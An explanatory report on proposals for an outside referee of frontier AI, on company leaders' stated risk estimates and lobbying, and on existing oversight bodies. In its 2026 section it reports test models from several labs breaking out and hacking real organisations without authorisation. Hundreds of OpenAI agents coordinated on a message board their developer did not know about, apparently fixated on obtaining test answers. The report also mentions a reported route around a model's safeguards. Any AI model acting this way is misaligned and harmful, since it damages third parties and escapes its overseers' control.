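# Proposals for an independent referee of advanced AI, and industry leaders' positions on catastrophic risk

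## What would a referee for AI do, and why is one wanted?

A referee for artificial intelligence (AI) is a body outside AI companies that watches, tests or judges their most capable systems. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI developer xAI, asked for one in 2023, and since the summer of 2026 the heads of several other AI companies have asked for something similar. Some propose a government agency, while others propose an industry-funded body, government-licensed private auditors, or examiners who work inside the companies. The proposals also differ on whether the referee could stop anything or only report what it saw.

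A *regulator* is a referee with legal power to make binding rules or enforce them. Many referees have no such power. For example, a research group may examine a model at a company's invitation, but the company risks only embarrassment if it ignores the findings. The word "referee" is therefore a little misleading, because several of the proposed AI referees would lack any power comparable to a football referee's power to send a player off.

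Nearly all the proposals concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The threshold varies with who drafts the rule, and can be based on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's spending, or the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer can estimate computing power and spending before training starts, but they are only indirect measures of danger. Test scores measure danger more directly but aren't available until the model exists.

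Most of these proposals aim to prevent *catastrophic* harm, meaning mass death, crippled infrastructure or permanent loss of human control. The debate focuses mainly on a few ways this could happen. A model could carry out a cyberattack on power grids or banks, or help someone else do so. It could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. People could also become unable to correct, contain or shut down an AI system, which is called *loss of control*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named all of these risks, along with serious economic disruption, in a September 2026 essay quoted in a Common Dreams opinion article.

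The remaining route, automated AI research, harms nobody directly, but the worry is that models able to do AI researchers' work would build stronger successors, which would build still stronger ones, faster than anyone could check them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, told CNN that this could raise the danger sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028. That is one insider's forecast, but if models do speed up AI research in this way, outsiders will have less time to examine each new model, so many people who fear this want a referee in place beforehand.

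### Five jobs

It is hard to debate whether AI needs a referee without first saying what the referee would do. It could do five jobs, which other industries often divide among separate bodies.

1. *Observing.* The body finds out what happened and tells people. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and publishes the causes, with recommendations. It cannot order an airline or a manufacturer to change anything. It does have a legal right to the wreckage and the records, and without that right its findings would be worth much less.
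2. *Writing standards.* The body sets down what good practice is. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American non-profit, writes an electrical code that binds nobody until a state or city adopts it as law.
3. *Testing.* The body measures a product against a standard, or just looks for faults. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US motor insurers pay for, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. A car with a poor rating can stay on sale.
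4. *Deciding on release.* The body gives or refuses permission. No company may market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The maker runs the trials and the agency judges the evidence, so a body can hold this job while doing little testing of its own.
5. *Punishing.* The body makes rule-breaking expensive. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that fines US stockbrokers and can bar them from the trade, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

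A company can accept the first three voluntarily by inviting observers, signing up to a standard and hiring testers, but it can also end these arrangements. Release decisions and punishments have to bind a company that would rather not comply, so they need to be backed by law or by a membership that firms need to keep. Licensing usually combines release decisions and punishment, because an authority that grants a licence can also withdraw it.

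Except for observing, the jobs also depend on each other. Nobody can sensibly refuse a release without some test result, or judge that result until someone has written down what counts as a pass. An observer, like a crash investigator, can start work before anyone has agreed on a standard. This makes observing the easiest job to set up and partly explains why Musk had settled on that version by the end of 2023.

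### The calls of 2017 to 2023

Musk had first proposed something much stronger. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that he told a meeting of US state governors in July 2017 that AI was a rare case for regulating in advance, because by the time governments reacted it would be too late. He contrasted AI with car accidents, air crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which had never put civilisation as a whole at risk, so society could let the rules follow the accidents. He also argued that a company that slowed down alone would have to explain to its shareholders why a rival was getting ahead, so he wanted regulators who could tell every developer to pause at the same time. Such regulators would have the power, included in the list above, to decide whether a model goes ahead, which no voluntary body has.

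Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was more specific. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license models above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He was asking for nearly all five jobs. People soon became suspicious of his motives, because OpenAI was then in the lead and licensing tends to burden newcomers more than large firms.

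On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics behind closed doors and asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. He said afterwards that everyone raised a hand. Musk told reporters that "it's important for us to have a referee". The companies disagreed about licensing, however. According to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that other companies favoured. Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed an authority that would audit certain AI systems for harms before licensing them. Musk had launched xAI that summer, so the referee he wanted would oversee his competitors as well as his own company.

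Seven weeks later Musk was at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration warning that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. He argued that insight had to come before oversight, and described the aim as a "third-party referee" that could watch the leading companies and, according to a Reuters report in The Star, "at least sound the alarm if they have concerns".

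The referee Musk proposed at Bletchley would have done little more than observe and raise concerns, whereas the regulators he described in his 2017 speech could have told everyone to stop. The weaker proposal was reasonable in that hardly anyone outside the companies knew enough about frontier models in 2023 to write good rules for them, but it was also the version that would burden developers least, including Musk's xAI. On stage with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, Musk conceded that regulation "will be annoying", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, but said that experience had taught people the value of a referee. Congress did not create a licensing agency, and several company heads became less supportive of the idea over the next two years.

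### Why the demand returned in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make a serious AI cyberattack a practical worry. The White House issued an executive order on AI in June. In July, AI systems attacked a real company without instructions from any criminal or foreign state.

The target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. It emerged in August that about 1,200 agents had found one another on a message board that OpenAI did not know about and exchanged more than 70,000 messages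 and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The known damage was small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

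Other developers then went through their own records, or had to answer for them:

- Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. Two of the three had noticed nothing, wrote Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.
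- Meta confirmed on 6 August that one of its models had behaved in a similar way during a test.
- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The model stopped of its own accord each time, Google said in a statement that appears in Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The cases vary in seriousness, and the attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest. None was a full loss of control, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased research model involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of the think tank's own loss-of-control scale, because the models had crossed the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems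 without anyone's specific authorisation.

The incidents do strongly support the case for an observer. OpenAI's July statement credited its own security team with spotting the unusual activity, but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out until Hugging Face went public. Both could be true if the team saw something odd and did not understand what it was, but an outsider cannot tell. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before, according to its own technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google did not tell the public about the Gemini incident until the *Wall Street Journal* had the story, four months after the event. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google had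 seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. They may have, but Google was the only judge of that.

The one outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives a fair idea of what observers can do without legal power. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, spent six days reconstructing events and published 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had requested the inquiry and confined it to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings of the preceding weeks fell largely outside that period, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

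A tester's independence from the developer does not guarantee that it can contain the models it tests. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached the internet because of a mistake in the set-up of tests that an outside contractor, Irregular, was running or helping to run. Irregular says that it has fixed the problem and is drafting standards for safer tests.

These incidents give the least support to the case for a referee that decides on releases, because they all happened in testing and not in products that customers were using. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) made this point about the first three companies, and it holds for Google too. OpenAI said that it had never meant to release the research model that took part in the attack. An agency that examined models on their way to market, as the drug regulator does with drugs, might never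 have seen it. Supporters of licensing can reply that an agency could license the developer instead of the product and set conditions for its internal tests, but that would be a much wider power than approving products.

A sceptic could point out that over the summer, without a referee, the main victim caught the intruder by itself, most of the companies published what they found, and nobody died. That is a reasonable description, but the outcome depended on the companies' goodwill and the intruders' limited aims. OpenAI found that its models were fixated on getting the answers to a test. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the companies had taken to notice.

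By mid-September Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down, with support from Altman and Musk, while President Donald Trump rejected limits and pointed to the race with China. Governments have since taken different approaches. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that frontier developers operating there would have to meet safety requirements, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and it proposed a new regulator to enforce these rules. Eight days later, California issued recommendations for state legislation to fill what it regards as a gap in federal oversight. The British government, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, declined to commit to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body.

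## What do industry leaders say about catastrophic risk?

Company heads mostly agree about how fast AI is improving, whether or not they want a referee. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain is probably "a few short years away". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, complains that AI developers talk too much about doom, but in *The Future is for Everyone* he also expects AI beyond human capacity within the next few years. They disagree about whether the greater danger is that people lose control of such systems or that a few companies and governments end up owning them.

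### What a stated probability means

Many people in the field express their fears as p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several estimates. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

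Each p(doom) is a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which the speaker would think a bet fair, not a measurement. An insurer can say that 1% of the houses in a valley flood each year because it has records of thousands of houses, but nobody has records of other civilisations that built advanced AI. Forecasters who state degrees of belief about elections or wars can earn trust over hundreds of questions, if the things they call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. Nobody can build up such a record of predictions about the end of the world. Hinton, who gives a figure himself, told CNN that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling".

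The estimates also cover different outcomes. Hinton's is about human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's 25%, which he gave Axios in 2025, was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Few of the estimates have an end date. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave one in September 2026, when he put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. Without a shared outcome and time period, Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% don't show that Amodei is more worried. These differences hardly matter when comparing Musk with LeCun, because their estimates are so far apart.

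Amodei has since gone off the flat number. In September 2026 Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him what chance he gave to AI killing everyone. He replied that he used to quote such figures because they were an easy way to say that things might go wrong, but that "a 10% chance" sounds like "a roll of the dice". He now prefers to separate the paths on which things go well from the paths on which they go badly, according to the long extracts in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

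P(disaster) = P(good path) × P(disaster on the good path) + P(bad path) × P(disaster on the bad path)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has an 80% chance of taking a good path, where the risk of disaster is 2%, and a 20% chance of taking a bad one, where it is 42%. The overall risk is then 1.6% + 8.4%, or 10%. If better rules raised the chance of the good path to 95%, the overall risk would fall to 4%, even though neither path had become safer. The single 10% figure doesn't show how much the risk depends on which path the world takes, which governments and companies can influence. Amodei returned to this point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejected the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

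Amodei is right that splitting the risk by path is more useful for policy, but anyone with an opinion on how likely the world is to take the good path still has an overall p(doom). He did not give Cooper the numbers a listener would need to work out his. His choice of paths also partly reflects his politics. He told Cooper that going too slowly would be dangerous too, because "the wrong people" would then control the technology, so his good path is one on which companies like Anthropic stay ahead.

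### Amodei: from disclosure to binding rules

Amodei has moved towards supporting stronger government powers more steadily than any of his rivals. In 2023 and 2024 he thought the risks were too poorly defined for detailed rules, and until early 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. In November 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few company heads, himself included, deciding the future of AI. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Amodei wanted heavier regulation.

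Amodei was still distancing himself from the people most worried about AI risk in January 2026. That month he published an essay warning against "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the essay caricatured people who were more worried than Amodei and asked for too little.

By June, Amodei was asking for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the danger was real. He proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own soon after that. He allowed that the most powerful systems might one day need controls closer to those on nuclear material.

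In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the whole industry to slow down, though not to halt, because AI was starting to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents with aims their developers never intended could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is easier to check than a p(doom) because it has a date and a rough size, but he said only that the damage could happen, so its absence would not prove him wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

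When Amodei wrote this, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, according to Axios, and some people dismissed the company's warnings as marketing. A reputation for caution probably does help Anthropic sell its models to banks and governments. But Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, so the share sale can't explain why he holds these views, though it might explain why he wrote this when he did.

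### Altman's two reversals

Sam Altman of OpenAI usually describes the worst case without estimating its probability. In January 2023 he called it "lights out for all of us". That May he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the same month Altman asked the Senate for the licensing agency described in the previous section.

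Two years later he told another Senate committee nearly the opposite. At a May 2025 Commerce Committee hearing, much of it about competition with China, he said it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful AI. He still accepted some regulation, as long as it didn't slow the companies down.

In the summer of 2026 Altman changed his position again, arguing in the *Financial Times* for an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counts him with Amodei and Hassabis among those who want outsiders to examine frontier models before their public release. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About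 The Race They Started* points out that he supported slowing down and the first part of Amodei's plan, but not the whole plan.

Each of these positions suited OpenAI when Altman took it. Licences would have protected its lead in 2023. In 2025 it had strong rivals and a White House that disliked regulation. In 2026 its own models had just broken into another company, and the government was already holding up releases. This doesn't prove he was insincere, because the evidence of danger had also become much stronger by 2026. His 2025 change is harder to defend on those grounds, because AI had not become any safer since 2023. OpenAI's conduct has also been mixed. It gave the US government an early look at GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but said it did not expect this to become standard practice.

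### Hassabis: cautious optimism

Hassabis has refused to give a p(doom), saying a number would suggest a precision nobody has. In a July 2025 podcast with Lex Fridman, he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. A year later, he said he expects the dangers to arrive in order: cyberattacks now, nuclear and biological threats perhaps soon, then the problem of controlling systems that improve themselves. He thinks developers can solve the technical problems if they have enough time, but says the commercial and geopolitical race leaves them too little.

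Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, all praised the plan. Hassabis also backed Amodei's essay in September, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google, which owns Hassabis's company, DeepMind, is one of the main competitors in the race he complains about, and was still keeping quiet about Gemini's break-ins when he published his plan.

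### Musk: government as a last resort

Musk has been asking for government oversight longer than any of the others. He says he used his only private meeting with President Barack Obama, in 2015, to argue for AI regulation. In March 2023 he told Tesla's investors that "some kind of, like, regulatory authority" should watch over AI development, and he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) also cites a *Financial Times* report that Musk was planning his own AI company by April 2023.

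That company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, and Musk wants much less from government than he used to. In July 2026 he proposed that leading developers give one another a week or two of early access to new models, and that the government act only if a company ignored a serious problem that a rival had found. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he doubted officials without deep technical knowledge could judge a release. In the same interview he suggested that the companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. Six large developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that does not include xAI.

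Musk recorded the interview before OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In September he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's call for a slowdown, but didn't say which policy he was endorsing. His present proposal, a two-week inspection by competitors, is hard to reconcile with his estimate of a 20% chance of disaster. People who expect that much risk would usually want stronger safeguards.

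### Zuckerberg: the danger of concentrated power

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published a memo of about 6,500 words arguing that the main danger is one company or government having too much power over AI. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

Zuckerberg has acknowledged the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, government surveillance and AI escaping human control, Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*. He proposes spreading AI widely so that people, institutions and competing AI systems keep one another in check. He wants developers to help governments fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but he opposes any policy that delays American releases "even by a month", because Chinese models might then get ahead.

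Zuckerberg also wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would "rush to build that future". This is a fair question for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei usually answers that if careful companies stood aside, authoritarian governments would build the technology instead, but Zuckerberg could use the same argument to defend his own objection to delays.

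Wide distribution is also Meta's business plan. On the day the memo came out, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Fortune (2026) read one passage, about developers who build AI mainly for companies and governments, as a veiled reference to Meta's rivals. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the memo "facile" and "self-serving". Four days before the memo, Meta had confirmed its own model's break-in. Zuckerberg's answer on oversight was to have Meta's board approve the safety criteria for releases and check that models meet them. This is a much weaker check than an outside referee, because he controls most of Meta's voting shares and can replace the board.

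### Microsoft, Nvidia and the sceptics

Nadella's praise for Hassabis's plan does not commit Microsoft to anything. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has been more outspoken. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he argued that societies must contain AI and synthetic biology, even though they are unlikely to succeed. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop work on any system that threatened to escape human control. As with the Meta board, Microsoft alone would decide whether a system posed that threat.

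Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the warnings themselves do harm. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had damaged the industry with talk about the end of the world. In 2025 he had claimed that Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie" on a podcast (Fortune, 2025). Huang favours one federal standard and has said that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt. The two also have a commercial conflict, because Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier models run on and Amodei wants tighter limits on selling them to China.

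LeCun's scepticism is mainly technical. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", because language models lacked lasting memory, real planning and an understanding of the physical world. The autonomous attacks of 2026 make his argument less reassuring, since the models could carry out long operations whether or not they planned in LeCun's sense. His new company is developing a different kind of AI, so he has a stake in the claim that current models are limited.

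The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is among the largest investors in AI companies, rejects the idea that AI poses a catastrophic risk. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called it a "category error" to think that AI might decide to kill people, since it is code that people write and run and has no goals of its own. Four months later he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. His argument has little bearing on the summer's break-ins, where the agents didn't need to want to hurt anyone to attack a real company.

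### Lobbying on two California bills

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to keep the ability to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which had not adopted any at the time.

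Anthropic first asked for a narrower version of California's SB 1047, in which the state could not sue a developer before any harm had happened. After Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, mainly required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while trade associations for the large technology companies lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers meet state requirements by following federal or European rules. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Anthropic later supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

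On these two bills, Anthropic and Musk came closest to doing what they had said. OpenAI's actions differed most from its statements, because it opposed SB 1047 even though the bill demanded much less than the licences Altman had requested a year earlier. Anthropic was not fully consistent either. It wanted to remove the state's power to act before harm occurred from SB 1047, but Amodei now wants the federal government to have a power close to that.

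### The money behind rival political committees

The same split appeared in the congressional elections of November 2026, with far more money behind it. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation, is a *super PAC*, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It had raised $125 million from donors including Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to override state AI laws with federal ones, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

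Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei himself gave $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave its money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

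In the end Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. OpenAI employees then protested so strongly that Brockman, who had already given $25 million in 2026, cancelled a second gift of the same size.

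Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win, which makes their results hard to compare. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Wiener, who wrote both California bills.

Individual donors gave even more. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million. Musk spent more than $445 million, about $224 million of it to help Republicans in Texas. AI was hardly his only reason for giving, but he had just agreed that AI should slow down, and most of what he spent seems to have gone to the party of a president who refuses to slow it.

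### Positions compared

| Person | Stated risk | Preferred overseer | Notable conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% that things go very badly (2025); since September 2026 he prefers to separate good and bad paths | A federal power to block unsafe models, like the FAA's | Anthropic supported SB 53 and gave about $40 million to Public First Action; its models broke into outside organisations during tests |
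| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No figure; "lights out for all of us" as the worst case (2023) | A licensing agency (2023); no approval before release (2025); an American-led international forum (2026) | OpenAI opposed SB 1047; its models attacked Hugging Face; its president funds Leading the Future |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "Definitely non-zero" (2025) | An industry-funded standards body under federal supervision | Google opposed SB 1047 and kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins for four months |
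| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | A government regulator (2017 and 2023); rival companies, with government as a last resort (2026) | Supported SB 1047; xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum; spent over $445 million on the 2026 elections |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No figure; worries most about concentrated power (2026) | Meta's own board, and competition between many AI systems | Meta opposed SB 1047; released an open-weight model days after confirming a break-in |
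| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | No figure | Praised Hassabis's standards body | Microsoft belongs to the Frontier Model Forum |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | No figure; containment is necessary but unlikely (2023) | For Microsoft's own systems, the company itself | Promised to stop work on any system that might escape control |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No figure; thinks that doom talk does harm (2026) | One federal standard instead of state laws | Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers |
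| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Rules for uses of AI, not for research | Opposed SB 1047; is building an alternative to language models |
| Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | Calls the idea a "category error" (2023) | Light federal regulation | Gave $116 million with Horowitz, mostly to Republicans; funds Leading the Future |

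## What can existing bodies already do?

Several public bodies already do part of a referee's work, so the company heads' proposals need to improve on what these bodies can do. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having all five jobs: observing, writing standards, testing, deciding on release and punishing. Most of the others have one or two.

| Body | Legal footing | Observing | Standards | Testing | Release | Punishing |
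|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Agreements with developers | By invitation | Voluntary guidance | By invitation | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | Export-control law, in a disputed reading | No | No | Through the centre above | Licences for foreign users | Penalties for breaking export rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | By invitation | Research and guidance | By invitation | No | No |
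| EU AI Office | AI Act | Can demand information | Helped to draft a voluntary code | Can evaluate models | Can restrict or withdraw models already on the market | Fines |
| California | SB 53 and general business law | Compulsory reports | No; developers write their own | No | No | Penalties and court orders |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Compulsory reports | No; developers write their own | No | No | Penalties |
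| US Federal Trade Commission | Consumer-protection law | Can demand documents | No | No | No | Settlements and court orders |

### Washington's voluntary review

In late May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an order on frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight. Musk had been calling for government oversight for about a decade, even though this order was only voluntary. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows the government 30 days with a new model. An early draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

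Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The developer can also decline to take part. The order bars officials from using the review scheme as authority for compulsory licensing.

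Even if every company took part, the review would have gaps. It covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at finding software flaws would not qualify for review. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order also has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable. A future president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order, which had required developers to share safety test results.

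The government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its scientists examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release. The June order does not name CAISI and only requires the agencies designing the review to consult Commerce through NIST's director.

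CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job in spring 2026 after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. An official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, then became acting director, and in August the department was still looking for a permanent one. Congressman Jay Obernolte wants to establish CAISI in law, which would make it harder for an administration to close or reshape it.

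### How Washington pulled Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for public use. Mythos lacks some of these and went only to selected customers. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

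Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said that officials described the method only verbally, and that it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders had little government evidence to compare with its account. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, which would mean that the government restricted a model it had already examined.

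In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that such letters, unlike ordinary export licences, do not need sign-off from other departments.

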